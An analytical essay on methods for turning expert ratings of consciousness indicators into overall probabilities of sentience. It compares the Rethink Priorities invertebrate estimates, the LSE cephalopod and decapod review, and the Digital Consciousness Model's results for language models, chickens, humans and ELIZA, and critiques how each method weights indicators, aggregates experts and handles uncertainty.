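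A defender of imprecise credences could reply that the rater should judge the two bets as a package and take both. This reply is harder to defend once the rater has refused bet A, because bet B then has the same possible payoffs as it would if nobody had offered bet A. If the rater may refuse bet B when it is the only offer, it is hard to explain why an earlier offer of bet A should matter.

Elga's objection is about betting, so it is stronger against using imprecise credences to make decisions than against using intervals to record evidence. A rater could write 0.3 to 0.7 to show how little is known about crabs, and a government deciding how fishers may treat them could still settle on one number before acting.

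The Digital Consciousness Model could also run its calculation at both ends of a credence interval. For the indicator that gives a 0.375 probability of consciousness if present and 0.09 if absent, a credence of 0.1 leads to a probability of 0.12 and a credence of 0.9 leads to 0.35, while a single credence of 0.5 leads to 0.23. Reporting the range from 0.12 to 0.35 would show readers how much the uncertainty about this indicator matters, without suggesting that anyone could tell 0.23 from 0.24.

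## From verbal labels to an overall estimate

Rethink Priorities never turned the 954 cells of its invertebrate table into an official sentience score for each organism. The four researchers on the team discussed it many times, but two favoured publishing probabilities and two opposed it. As a compromise, they wrote an unofficial opinion piece a few months after the project ended, in which Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues each gave a personal view.

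Jason Schukraft argued against scores because the table's 53 indicators aren't equally important, and the importance of each one often depends on the context in which an animal shows it. For instance, octopuses carry coconut shells around to use as dens, but some scientists point out that nobody has run the controlled experiments that could show whether this is sophisticated tool use or has a simpler explanation. Weighing all 53 indicators properly would take expertise in biology, philosophy and neuroscience. Without a clear method for weighing them, other researchers would also struggle to criticise or improve the scores.

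Schukraft also doubted that scores would be very useful. A charity is more likely to run a campaign for insects in general than for one species of fruit fly, and a score for the fly might not apply to other insects. Even a reliable score for a large group would leave out how much each animal's life matters. If social insects have a 25% chance of being sentient and birds have a 95% chance, a charity still can't decide which to help without some idea of how many days of insect life are worth one day of bird life.

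He also expected readers to skip the evidence and put the numbers straight into cost-effectiveness calculations, saying that "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". And he worried that biologists whose help the team needed might take the team less seriously if it published probabilities with no tested method behind them.

These are mostly reasons not to publish a number yet. Schukraft thought that anyone working on invertebrate sentience should regularly record their own estimates, and he did rank the animals roughly. He considered octopuses, squid and cuttlefish clearly the best candidates among invertebrates, and thought the evidence much stronger for decapods and social insects than for jellyfish, earthworms or roundworms. Even a rough ranking requires some view of which indicators matter most, so declining to give a score doesn't avoid having to weigh them.

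### The researchers' personal estimates

The other three researchers did give estimates. Daniela Waldhorn graded each organism in words, because she thought the field too immature for informative numbers. Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) gave probabilities. These are some of the verbal grades and ranges that Rethink Priorities published as personal opinions:

| Organism | Waldhorn: is it conscious? | Davis: probability of sentience |
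|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Very probably yes | 30% to 90% |
| Crabs | Probably yes | 5% to 60% |
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5% to 50% |
| Honey bees | Probably yes | 2% to 50% |
| Ants | Possibly yes | 2% to 50% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | About 0.001% to 5% |
| Earthworms | Probably no | About 0.001% to 20% |
| *C. elegans* | Probably no | About 0% to less than 1% |

The researchers had all worked on the same table, yet they disagreed about how the animals ranked as well as about the numbers. Waldhorn put honey bees above ants, while Davis gave them the same range. Waldhorn also put sea hares above earthworms, while Davis's range extended much higher for earthworms than for sea hares.

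Waldhorn wrote criteria for each of her categories. For "very probably yes", she looked for complex and flexible behavior and direct evidence of features that experts generally consider necessary for consciousness, such as nociceptors and centralised information processing. "Possibly yes" was for animals that behave in sophisticated ways but whose pain anatomy is unclear. She graded honey bees "probably yes", apparently because of their learning, social behavior and communication. But they seem to fit "possibly yes", since she says there is little evidence that they have a pain system. Written criteria made her reasoning easier to follow, but she still had to decide how much good evidence of one kind could make up for missing evidence of another.

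Davis gave little credit for conditioned learning. The team had found it to some extent in every group it studied, including single-celled organisms, and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He concluded that the behavior isn't very impressive, though he could have taken its prevalence as weak evidence that sentience is widespread. He also warned that his numbers probably weren't well calibrated and that the order of the animals was likely more informative than any single figure. He thought that a probability for many invertebrates is mainly a forecast of what future studies will find. One reader suggested making that explicit by having each researcher predict what their probability would be after another 1,000 hours of research.

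Hurford relied especially on centralized information processing, learning from context, learning from others, long-lasting changes in behavior, flexible tool use and play. He raised his probability for fruit flies from 10% to 30% over the project but left sea hares at 5%. The size of the change is uncertain because he hadn't written down his earlier probabilities and reconstructed them from memory. His main reasons for doubt were publication bias and the possibility that a future theory of consciousness will make behavior less relevant.

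Hurford acknowledged that his numbers might not be well calibrated, but he thought they expressed his views more clearly than words could and made disagreements more precise. Comparing Waldhorn with Davis supports his point about disagreements. Waldhorn's "probably yes" and Davis's "2% to 50%" look like a sharp disagreement about honey bees, but nobody can measure it without knowing what probability Waldhorn had in mind.

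### What adding up labels assumes

A method that seems more objective is to give each label in the table a score, such as 0 for "likely no", 1 for "lean no", 2 for "lean yes" and 3 for "likely yes", and add up each animal's scores. This assumes the steps between labels are equal.

Suppose "lean no" is worth 1 point, "lean yes" 2 and "likely yes" 3. An animal with two indicators rated "lean yes" then totals 4, as does an animal with one rated "likely yes" and one rated "lean no". If "likely yes" were worth 4 points instead, the second animal would lead by 5 to 4. If "lean yes" were worth 2.5 points instead, the first would lead by 5 to 4. All three scoring systems keep the labels in the same order, so the order alone can't determine which animal should rank higher.

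Equal steps are fairly reasonable for the invertebrate table because its four credence buckets are equally wide. They would be less reasonable if most credences behind "likely yes" were close to 1. Waldhorn's grades have no such basis for equal steps, and she warned that the differences between neighbouring categories aren't necessarily equal.

Adding scores also assumes that every indicator is equally strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one animal has a single indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4, and another has two independent indicators with ratios of 1.2 each. With a prior of 1/6 for each animal and no other evidence, the first has a 0.44 probability of being sentient and the second 0.22. Counting indicators would instead give the second animal twice the score of the first.

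Some indicators also overlap. An animal that meets the invertebrate table's strict indicator for nociception will almost always meet the loose one too, so a total would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Eight criteria and a threshold

In 2020, the UK government asked a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) to assess whether cephalopods and decapods are sentient, so that it could decide whether animal welfare law should cover them. In LSE's *invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023), a member of the team explained that, under its method, the probability of sentience rises with the number of indicators researchers find.

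Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, used eight indicators, which they call criteria. They rated their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion, on a scale from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". These are the ratings for three of the groups:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Nautiluses |
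|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers or similar chemicals, including the body's own, change responses to harm | High | Very high | Low |
| 5. Trading off harm against reward | Medium | Low | Low |
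| 6. Flexible protection of an injured body part | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. Associative learning about harm | Very high | High | Medium |
| 8. Seeking or valuing painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria rated high or very high** | **7** | **5** | **1** |

These ratings combine a judgement about the animal with a judgement about the evidence. "High" means the reviewers were convinced, though some reasonable doubt remained, and "very high" means no reasonable doubt remained. "Medium" means they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means there was little evidence either way, so the "low" for nerve pathways in crabs differs from a "lean no" in the invertebrate table, which would mean that crabs probably lack them.

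To reach an overall grade, Birch and colleagues counted only the criteria with high or very high confidence:

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | What the reviewers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; more research isn't urgent |
| 5 or 6 | Strong | Treat them as sentient in animal welfare law |
| 3 or 4 | Substantial | Consider legal protection, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
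| 2 | Some | Don't rule out sentience |
| 0 or 1 | Unknown or unlikely | Call sentience unknown if the other criteria are uncertain, and unlikely if good research shows them absent |

Octopuses therefore have very strong evidence of sentience, true crabs have strong evidence, and sentience in nautiluses is unknown. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a later journal article that uses the same framework, gives true crabs the same grade. The brown crab's wound guarding falls under the sixth criterion, one of the three on which crabs are rated "very high".

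A fixed rule makes the grades easy to check. In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton lists caridean shrimps among the animals with substantial evidence. But the review gives them a high or very high rating on only two criteria, which counts as "some evidence" under the rule.

Birch and colleagues considered giving each criterion a numerical weight but decided against it because the weights would be partly arbitrary. Counting the criteria doesn't remove this problem, since it gives each a weight of one. The reviewers themselves say that the eighth criterion is particularly compelling, while the first could only be a small part of the case. Yet by their count, an animal that met only the first three criteria would have "substantial" evidence, and one that met only the sixth and eighth would have "some".

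The first three criteria also overlap. An animal can't have pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both nociceptors and those regions, so anyone confident of the third criterion must be confident of the first two. Strong evidence about the pathways is therefore enough to meet three of the eight criteria and reach a grade of "substantial" without any behavioral evidence.

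The reviewers would probably reply that nobody should apply the rule mechanically, since they call it a rule of thumb and ask users to consider the differences between the criteria. They also looked beyond the rule when they recommended legal protection for all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses. The law already protects every vertebrate on the basis of research on relatively few species, and they thought it consistent to treat these invertebrates the same way.

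Cut-offs make the grades sensitive to small changes. Crabs meet exactly five criteria, two of them rated "high". If new doubts lowered either rating to "medium", the grade would fall from "strong" to "substantial", even though the overall evidence had hardly changed. But an animal could rise from "low" to "medium" on several criteria without changing its grade.

An update to the cephalopod review shows how much the counts can depend on judgement. In an earlier manuscript of *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues credited octopuses with seven criteria, and cuttlefish and squid with four each. The published version (2026) credits octopuses and cuttlefish with six each and squid with five. The evidence rating for octopuses fell from "very strong" to "strong", while the rating for cuttlefish rose from "substantial" to "strong". Squid remained at "substantial", although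 five criteria would count as "strong" under the 2021 rule.

That flexibility seems intentional. Schnell and colleagues say they don't want an "algorithmic evaluation" that leaves no role for expert judgement. They also tried to limit double counting by treating an animal's giving itself painkillers and its giving something up to get them as two ways of meeting the same criterion. Sneddon and colleagues' older list has a separate entry for each.

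### Simulating which indicators an animal has

Rethink Priorities returned to its labels in a project that ran from May 2021 to October 2022 and aimed to compare animals' welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* describes a welfare range as essentially how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be relative to those of humans. The researchers also needed a probability that each animal is sentient, because an animal that feels nothing has no pleasures or pains to compare.

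Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team obtained these probabilities for 18 kinds of animal. She used the same credence buckets as the invertebrate table. If an animal has a "likely yes" for an indicator, the program picks a random probability between 75% and 100%, then marks the indicator as present with that probability. It does this for every indicator and adds up the ones that are present. It repeats this process 10,000 times for each animal, which produces a distribution of totals instead of a single score.

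Picking a random probability within the bucket gives the same distribution as using the midpoint every time, and doesn't account for uncertainty about where in the bucket the credence falls. The program makes a new pick for each indicator in every run, so an indicator rated "likely yes" is present in 87.5% of runs on average. To represent a rater whose "likely yes" credences are all near 75%, the program would have to use the same low position in the bucket for every indicator in a run.

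Users of the program must decide whether "likely no" and "lean no" mean that an indicator is definitely absent or leave some chance that it is present. They must also decide whether an indicator rated "unknown" has any chance of being present, and how much extra weight to give the indicators they are most confident matter for sentience. Duffy kept the nonzero probabilities for "likely no" and "lean no", set "unknown" to zero, and gave the most trusted indicators five times the weight of the others.

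Her choice for the "no" labels seems right. Rethink Priorities found that evidence of a trait's absence is rare, so a "no" often leaves considerable doubt. Setting these labels to zero would also create an odd jump, because raising an indicator's credence from 49% to 51% would raise its contribution to the total from 0 to 0.625.

Duffy converted an animal's total into a probability of sentience by comparing it with a total for processes that can operate unconsciously in humans. The probability rises above a starting value if the animal's total is higher and falls below that value if it is lower. This resembles Bayesian updating, but Duffy acknowledges that the analogy isn't exact. She also made the adjustment smaller by using an exponent of 1/4, which shrinks a twofold difference between totals to a factor of about 1.19. Duffy says that an exponent of 1/2, which would leave a factor of about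 1.41, would have been equally justified.

The starting values came from the 2019 opinion piece. Duffy gave equal weight to the estimates by Davis, Hurford and Waldhorn, after converting Waldhorn's words into ranges. "Probably yes" became 65% to 90%, which doesn't overlap with Davis's range of 2% to 50% for honey bees.

These opinions largely determined the results. The table shows the average probabilities before and after the program took the indicators into account, using only those that the team was confident matter for sentience:

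| Animal | Starting probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Bees | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Crabs | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ants | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The estimate for black soldier flies changed the most, falling from 0.46 to 0.29. For the other 17 animals, the average moved by less than 0.08. The starting probabilities already reflected the researchers' reading of much of the same evidence, so perhaps they shouldn't have moved far. For the same reason, the final figures aren't an independent check on the 2019 opinions, and the program may have counted some of the evidence twice.

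Davis warned in 2019 that putting his point estimates directly into a cost-effectiveness analysis was "probably foolhardy" and that ranges would be better. Duffy used ranges, and her results show how much the researchers disagreed. For bees, the middle 90% of the final probabilities runs from 0.04 to 0.91. Rethink Priorities describes the project's welfare range estimates as the best available "placeholders".

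### One set of ratings, several totals

Suppose that an animal, P, has ten indicators, of which four are "likely yes", three "lean yes", two "lean no" and one "likely no". With the midpoints of the buckets, the expected number of indicators is

4 × 0.875 + 3 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.125 = 6.25

A second animal, Q, has five indicators rated "likely yes" and five rated "likely no". The totals for both depend on how one treats the labels:

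| Treatment of the labels | Animal P | Animal Q |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of every bucket | 6.25 | 5.0 |
| Bottom of every bucket | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| Top of every bucket | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Midpoints for "yes" labels, zero for "no" labels | 5.375 | 4.375 |
| One point for any "yes" | 7 | 5 |
| One point for "likely yes" only | 4 | 5 |

P's total ranges from 4 to 7.5 on the same evidence. P scores higher than Q under every treatment except the last, which counts "lean yes" as zero. Setting the "no" labels to zero has a smaller effect here, lowering each total by less than one.

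P's expected number of indicators would be 5.0 if every credence were at the bottom of its bucket and 7.5 if every credence were at the top. The actual number could vary more. If the indicators are independent and the midpoints are right, P has between five and eight of them in about 88% of simulated runs. If some indicators tend to occur together, the expected number is still 6.25, but the actual number varies more.

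A threshold can give a very different impression from an expected total. Suppose a rule requires at least five indicators rated "likely yes", roughly as the LSE review requires high confidence in five criteria for a grade of "strong". P fails because only four of its indicators have that rating. Yet on the same assumptions, there is about a 91% chance that P has at least five of the ten indicators. The rule ignores the three "lean yes" ratings, which together add almost two indicators to the expected total. Such a rule may be sensible for a government that wants firm evidence for each criterion before it changes the law, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many indicators the animal has.

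Unequal weights can matter as much as the treatment of the labels. With equal weights, P's expected total is 62.5% of the maximum. If one of its "likely yes" indicators counts five times as much as each other indicator, it rises to about 70%. If the "likely no" indicator gets that weight instead, the total falls to about 48%.

None of these percentages is a probability that P is sentient. An expected total of 6.25 out of ten would be strong evidence of sentience if non-sentient animals usually had two of the indicators, but very weak evidence if they usually had six.

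## From numeric credences to an overall estimate

The Digital Consciousness Model can turn its experts' credences into a probability of consciousness because its labels for support and demandingness include an assumption about how often non-conscious systems have each indicator.

### From a credence to a list of indicators

The calculation starts by randomly marking each indicator as present or absent, using the mean expert credence as the probability that it is present. If the mean credence that language models can plan is 0.8, the program marks planning as present in about 80% of runs. Each run therefore produces a complete list of indicators, with no uncertainty about which are present.

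The program then uses the list to calculate the probability of consciousness under one stance. The indicators change the probabilities of 70 narrow properties that Shiller and colleagues call subfeatures, such as being able to shift focus when a task changes. The subfeatures change the probabilities of 20 broader features, such as attention, and the features change the probability of consciousness. Each stance has its own links between features and consciousness, but all stances start with the same links between indicators and subfeatures and between subfeatures and features.

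Each list produces one probability. Shiller and colleagues repeat the process with hundreds of lists and average the results, so the final estimate reflects the experts' uncertainty. If planning is present in 80% of the lists, those lists supply 80% of the probabilities being averaged.

They do this for all 13 stances and then average the results, weighting each stance by its plausibility. The weights come from a pilot survey in which 13 consciousness experts rated the stances from 0 to 10, although five of them left one or two stances unrated. The highest mean rating was 5.9, for "Computational analogy", which is based on resemblance to human information processing, and the lowest was 1.7, for "Field mechanisms", which links consciousness to electromagnetic fields. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means gives weights of about 3% to 11%, compared with 7.7% if all the stances counted equally.

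This last step isn't Bayesian, because the evidence about a system never changes the weight of a stance. That matters most for humans, because if a stance gives them a low probability of consciousness, the obvious conclusion is that something is wrong with the stance or with the indicators chosen for it. Shiller and colleagues make this point, but the weights don't reflect it.

### Results for language models, chickens, humans and ELIZA

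Every system started from a prior of 1/6, or about 0.17. The table gives the median results.

| System | All stances, weighted by plausibility | Range across single stances |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.03 at most |

The plausibility weights hardly matter. With equal weights, the figure for chickens is 0.47 and the others are the same to the precision shown.

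The evidence about language models lowered the probability under nine stances and raised it under four. The highest result, 0.57, came from the "cognitive complexity" stance, which is based on how rich and interconnected a system's processing is. Chickens scored higher than language models under every stance except that one and the "person-like" stance, which is based on whether dealing with a system feels like dealing with a person. The results for chickens fall roughly into a low group and a high group, so 0.49 is more a midpoint between the groups than a figure close to many of the individual results.

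Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious or that chickens have a 50% chance, mainly because they chose the prior for convenience. The model gives humans a probability of 0.85, which is lower than almost anyone would give, but it leaves out what people know from their own experience. The blog post *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* compares the calculation to the reasoning of a Martian who arrives on Earth giving every entity a 1 in 6 chance of being conscious, then learns which indicators each one has. For that Martian, 0.85 might be reasonable. With a prior of 0.5, the figure for humans rises to 0.95.

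A second reason for caution is that averaging treats the 13 stances as if they covered every possibility, but the correct theory of consciousness may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

Shiller and colleagues have more confidence in the direction and strength of the evidence, which they express as likelihood ratios of about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for language models and 0.05 for ELIZA. (The ELIZA figure looks like a mistake, since a drop in probability from 1/6 to 0.006 implies a ratio of about 0.03.) A ratio of 0.43 is fairly weak evidence against consciousness and would lower a credence of 0.5 to about 0.30.

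### One indicator in a simplified model

With 206 indicators and several layers, it is hard to see how any one credence affects the overall estimate. The following simplified example has one layer, which connects a single indicator directly to consciousness, and leaves out the features, the stances and the uncertainty about the likelihood ratios. The indicator has moderate support and is moderately demanding, a combination for which Shiller and colleagues list approximate likelihood ratios of 2.4 if the indicator is present and 0.55 if it is absent.

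The prior odds are 0.2. If the indicator is present, the odds become 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48, which is a probability of 0.324. If it is absent, they become 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, a probability of 0.099. With a credence *c* that the indicator is present, the average over many draws is

0.324*c* + 0.099(1 − *c*)

A credence of 0.8 therefore gives 0.279, and a credence of 0.4 gives 0.189.

The second result is surprising because a credence of 0.4, which would be a "lean no" in the invertebrate table, raises the probability of consciousness from 0.167 to 0.189. The estimate stays at the prior only if the credence is 0.30, which one could call the neutral credence for this indicator, and any higher credence raises the estimate.

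The neutral credence is the model's estimate of the share of all systems that have the indicator. The two likelihood ratios imply that about 58% of conscious systems have it and 24% of the others. If 100 of 600 systems are conscious, about 58 conscious and 122 non-conscious systems have the indicator, for a total of 180, or 30%. A system with a 40% chance of having it is therefore a slightly better candidate for consciousness than an average system.

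Other indicators have very different neutral credences. These examples use the same simplification, with ratios calculated from the model's tallies:

| Support and demandingness | Neutral credence | Example of a rating | Estimate after the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming support, overwhelmingly demanding | 0.16 | 0.20, a "likely no" | 0.20 |
| Moderate support, moderately demanding | 0.30 | 0.40, a "lean no" | 0.19 |
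| Strong support, strongly undemanding | 0.90 | 0.80, a "likely yes" | 0.15 |

In the last row, a "likely yes" lowers the estimate. This makes sense if nearly every system has the indicator, because a one in five chance of lacking it then counts against the system. But a reader who saw only the rating would expect it to raise the estimate. Duffy's program for the invertebrate labels avoids this surprise in one sense, since a higher credence always adds to an animal's total. However, the program then has to compare that total with something, which again requires deciding what is normal.

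### What the expert's number means

Averaging the two posteriors is an example of Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Ordinary updating requires someone to become certain of the evidence. Jeffrey's rule covers cases where they only become more or less sure of it, such as when they see a piece of cloth by candlelight and think it is probably green. The rule is

new P(conscious) = P(conscious if present) × *c* + P(conscious if absent) × (1 − *c*)

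For a single indicator, the average over many draws reproduces this exactly.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that an expert's credence is final, meaning that it already reflects everything the expert knows, including how common the indicator is, and so replaces the model's initial figure of 0.30. The rule also assumes that whatever moved the expert's credence has no further bearing on consciousness, so the figures of 0.324 and 0.099 stay the same. This second assumption fails if an expert gives a low credence for consistent preferences because they doubt that any machine could be conscious.

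The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a different method, called virtual evidence, which treats the rating as an observation, like a reading from an unreliable instrument. One then estimates how many times more probable that rating would be if the indicator were present than if it were absent. A simple choice for this ratio is *c* / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the rating. A rating of 0.8 then has a ratio of 4, while a rating of 0.5 has a ratio of 1 and leaves the overall estimate unchanged.

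For a rating of 0.8, the odds that the indicator is present start at 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. So the rating raises the probability of the indicator to 0.63 instead of 0.8, and the probability of consciousness becomes 0.63 × 0.324 + 0.37 × 0.099 = 0.241. The two methods compare as follows:

| Rating | Jeffrey conditioning | Virtual evidence |
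|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.189 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

At 0.4 the methods disagree about whether the rating is evidence for consciousness or against it.

Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence can both be right, depending on what the expert meant. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of systems have the indicator, then sees test results that are four times as probable with the indicator as without it. Their final credence that this system has it should be 0.63. If they report 0.63, Jeffrey conditioning gives an overall estimate of 0.241. If they report only how strongly the tests point to the indicator, as if they had started from an even chance, they write 0.8, and virtual evidence also gives 0.241.

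The errors come from using each number with the wrong method. Jeffrey conditioning on the 0.8 gives 0.279, which is too high because the 0.8 leaves out how rare the indicator is. Treating the 0.63 as virtual evidence gives 0.194, which is too low because this counts the rarity twice.

Jeffrey conditioning seems the better match for the Digital Consciousness Model's survey, in which experts gave their credence that a system has the property. An expert on language models presumably answers from what they know about language models, and there is no reason to mix in a general rate of 30%. The method works less well when an expert has no idea and writes 0.5. An expert in that position who accepted the model's assumptions should write 0.30, but the survey questions don't include how common each indicator is supposed to be. The 0.5 will therefore count as mild evidence of consciousness in the model.

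Virtual evidence would fix this, but it assumes that experts write 0.8 exactly four times as often when an indicator is present as when it is absent, which may not be true. Shiller and colleagues dropped the idea of treating the experts' answers as evidence because such ratios are hard to choose. An easier remedy would be to ask each expert how common they think the property is among systems in general. Comparing the two answers would show whether an expert who writes 0.5 thinks the system is more likely, less likely or about as likely to have the property as systems in general.

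### Ten indicators at once

Small differences in the credence for a single indicator matter little. In the simplified model, a credence of 0.51 gives an estimate of 0.21, and a credence of 0.74 gives 0.27. The invertebrate table labels both credences "lean yes".

With ten such indicators, the differences compound. If *k* of the ten are present in a draw, the odds of consciousness are

0.2 × 2.4^*k* × 0.55^(10 − *k*)

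Each extra indicator multiplies the odds by about 4.4. A draw with three indicators present gives a probability of 0.04, five give 0.44, and seven give 0.94. These are the averages when all ten indicators have the same credence:

| Credence in every indicator | One indicator, by draws | Ten indicators, by draws | Ten indicators, by virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
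| 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Ten ratings of "lean yes" could therefore mean an even chance of consciousness or something close to 90%. This is probably the best reason to record numbers when the ratings will be used in a calculation. The problem arises mainly when the credences cluster at one end of the bucket. If they are spread evenly across it, the midpoint of 0.625 is a good substitute for all of them, and the overall estimate is about 0.72.

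The row for 0.50 suggests a problem with the drawing method. If ten experts answered 0.50 because they didn't know either way, the probability of consciousness would rise from 0.17 to 0.47, although nobody had learned anything. For ten ratings of 0.4, one method gives a probability of 0.28 and the other gives 0.05.

The full Digital Consciousness Model dampens these effects. If a feature stands between an indicator and consciousness, and both links are as strong as the one in the simplified model, the indicator's likelihood ratio when present falls from 2.4 to about 1.4. Indicators that share a subfeature also can't together raise the probability of consciousness more than the subfeature itself would, even if ten of them made its presence certain. Shiller and colleagues introduced subfeatures partly to impose this limit. In their example, a system takes 20 tests of grammar and two of meaning,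 and the grammar tests shouldn't decide whether it is good at language just because there are more of them.

So the table exaggerates what would happen to ten related indicators, but it is a fair warning about indicators that bear on separate features.

### What averaging the experts hides

The model averages the experts' credences before it draws any samples. For a single indicator, averaging first doesn't change the estimate. If every expert gives a credence of 0.5, the simplified model gives 0.212. If half give 0 and half give 1, the mean credence is still 0.5, so the result is the same. Running the simplified model separately for each expert would give results of 0.099 and 0.324, which also average to 0.212.

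What gets lost is the reason for the 0.5, as with the two experts who disagreed about what a preference is.

Averaging can also change the estimate when there are two or more indicators. The table shows three pairs of experts rating two indicators, A and B, each with ratios of 2.4 and 0.55. The mean credence for each indicator is 0.5 in every case.

| The two experts' views | First expert's result | Second expert's result | Average of their results | Result from mean credences |
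|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.5 for A and for B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One is sure of both, the other is sure of neither's presence and rules both out | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| One is sure of A only, the other of B only, and each rules out the rest | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In the last row, both experts would get an estimate of 0.21, but averaging their credences before computing the estimate gives 0.25. A quarter of the draws then contain both indicators and a quarter contain neither, although both experts are certain that the system has exactly one. The draws with both indicators raise the estimate by more than the draws with neither lower it.

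One way around this would be to pick an expert at random for each run and use only that expert's credences. The average would then match the experts' own conclusions, and the results would show how much those conclusions vary. But this method requires complete surveys, and only six of the experts on language models answered every question.

The stance ratings have the same problem. One respondent gave computational analogy 10 out of 10 and biological analogy, which looks for similarities to living organisms, 0. Another gave them 0 and 9. In the final weights, the two stances are about equally plausible, which neither respondent believes. This matters little for language models, since both stances count strongly against them, but it could matter a lot for a silicon system that thinks like a human.

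### What independent draws distort

In each run, the program randomly marks each indicator as present or absent, independently of the others, using its credence as the probability that it is present. Shiller and colleagues illustrate this with two indicators, A with a credence of 0.8 and B with 0.9. Both are present in 72% of runs and both absent in 2%. But if researchers can recognise A only in systems that clearly have B, both would be present in 80% of runs and both absent in 10%.

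Indicators of consciousness probably tend to occur together, so randomly drawing each one as present or absent independently of the others produces too many lists with a mix of the two and too few in which nearly all are present or nearly all are absent. Shiller and colleagues expect this to make some abilities look less significant than they are.

It also explains why, in the table for ten indicators, ten credences of 0.30 lower the estimate to 0.13, even though a credence of 0.30 is neutral for one indicator. In the simplified model, a conscious system has about six of the ten indicators on average and a non-conscious one has two or three. A randomly chosen system should therefore have six or more about 11% of the time. Independent tosses that give each indicator a 0.30 chance of being present produce six or more only about 5% of the time, so the lists that would point most strongly to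 consciousness come up too rarely.

A separate assumption causes an error in the opposite direction. When the program updates on a list of indicators, it treats those of the same subfeature as independent given that subfeature. If two of them measure the same ability, the program counts that ability twice. Shiller and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. They think that the shared subfeatures limit the error.

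Nobody has measured either of the two errors, so it is unclear whether they cancel out. The first is fairly easy to test by rerunning the model with the same random number for all the indicators of a subfeature, so that they are present or absent together as often as their credences allow. If the results barely changed, drawing each indicator independently would be a harmless simplification. The second is harder to test because it requires an estimate of how much the indicators overlap.

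### Switching indicators on and off by hand

In the worked examples in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set each of 37 indicators to active or inactive, rather than giving it a credence, and calculate what follows. Their framework takes its labels for diagnostic strength from the Digital Consciousness Model, which Arvo Muñoz Morán also worked on.

The framework sorts theories of consciousness into five levels, according to which description of a system they consider decisive:

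| Level | What matters for consciousness | Number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour | 9 |
| 2 | The computations behind the behaviour | 7 |
| 3 | How the system's physical parts affect one another | 7 |
| 4 | Keeping itself alive, as an organism does | 6 |
| 5 | Interaction between an organism and its surroundings | 8 |

The calculation gives a probability for each level, then averages the five, weighting each by how likely its level is to be the decisive one. By default, a system's chance of having what consciousness requires at one level is 80% if it has it at the level below in the table, and 20% if it doesn't.

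Chandaria and colleagues set the indicators for language models twice, once from an optimist's view and once from a sceptic's. The optimist activates most of the indicators at levels 1 and 2, citing, for example, experiments that seem to show a model monitoring its own states. The optimist leaves nearly all the indicators at the other three levels inactive, because the system has no body and nothing at stake in its own survival. The sceptic activates only the indicators for passing conversational tests of consciousness, reasoning that imitating human writing is enough to pass them. With equal weights for the levels, the overall estimate is 0.397 under the optimist's settings and 0.005 under the sceptic's.

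Changing the weights changes some of these figures a great deal:

| Settings | Equal weights | 40% each on levels 1 and 2 | 40% each on levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, optimist | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

A human with every indicator active gets 1.000 under any weights, and a thermostat with two active indicators gets 0.000. Chandaria and colleagues made up the settings for illustration and warn against reading the spread as a measured range for the probability of consciousness.

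The optimist's 0.397 is an average of confident and opposite answers, as with the experts who answer 0 and 1, and doesn't reflect moderate doubt. The first two columns of figures are only possible together if levels 1 and 2 are each close to 1 and the other three are close to 0, which makes the average about two fifths, or 0.4. The optimist is almost certain that a language model is conscious if behaviour or computation is what matters, and almost certain that it isn't otherwise.

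Setting the indicators by hand loses information, because a rater who is 51% sure an indicator is present and one who is 99% sure both have to switch it on. Each set of settings is in effect a single list like the hundreds that the Digital Consciousness Model draws, except that a person chose it. Chandaria and colleagues include an example in which about half the indicators are active at random, which is much like one draw with every credence at 0.5. It gives 0.294, and another random half could give a quite different result.

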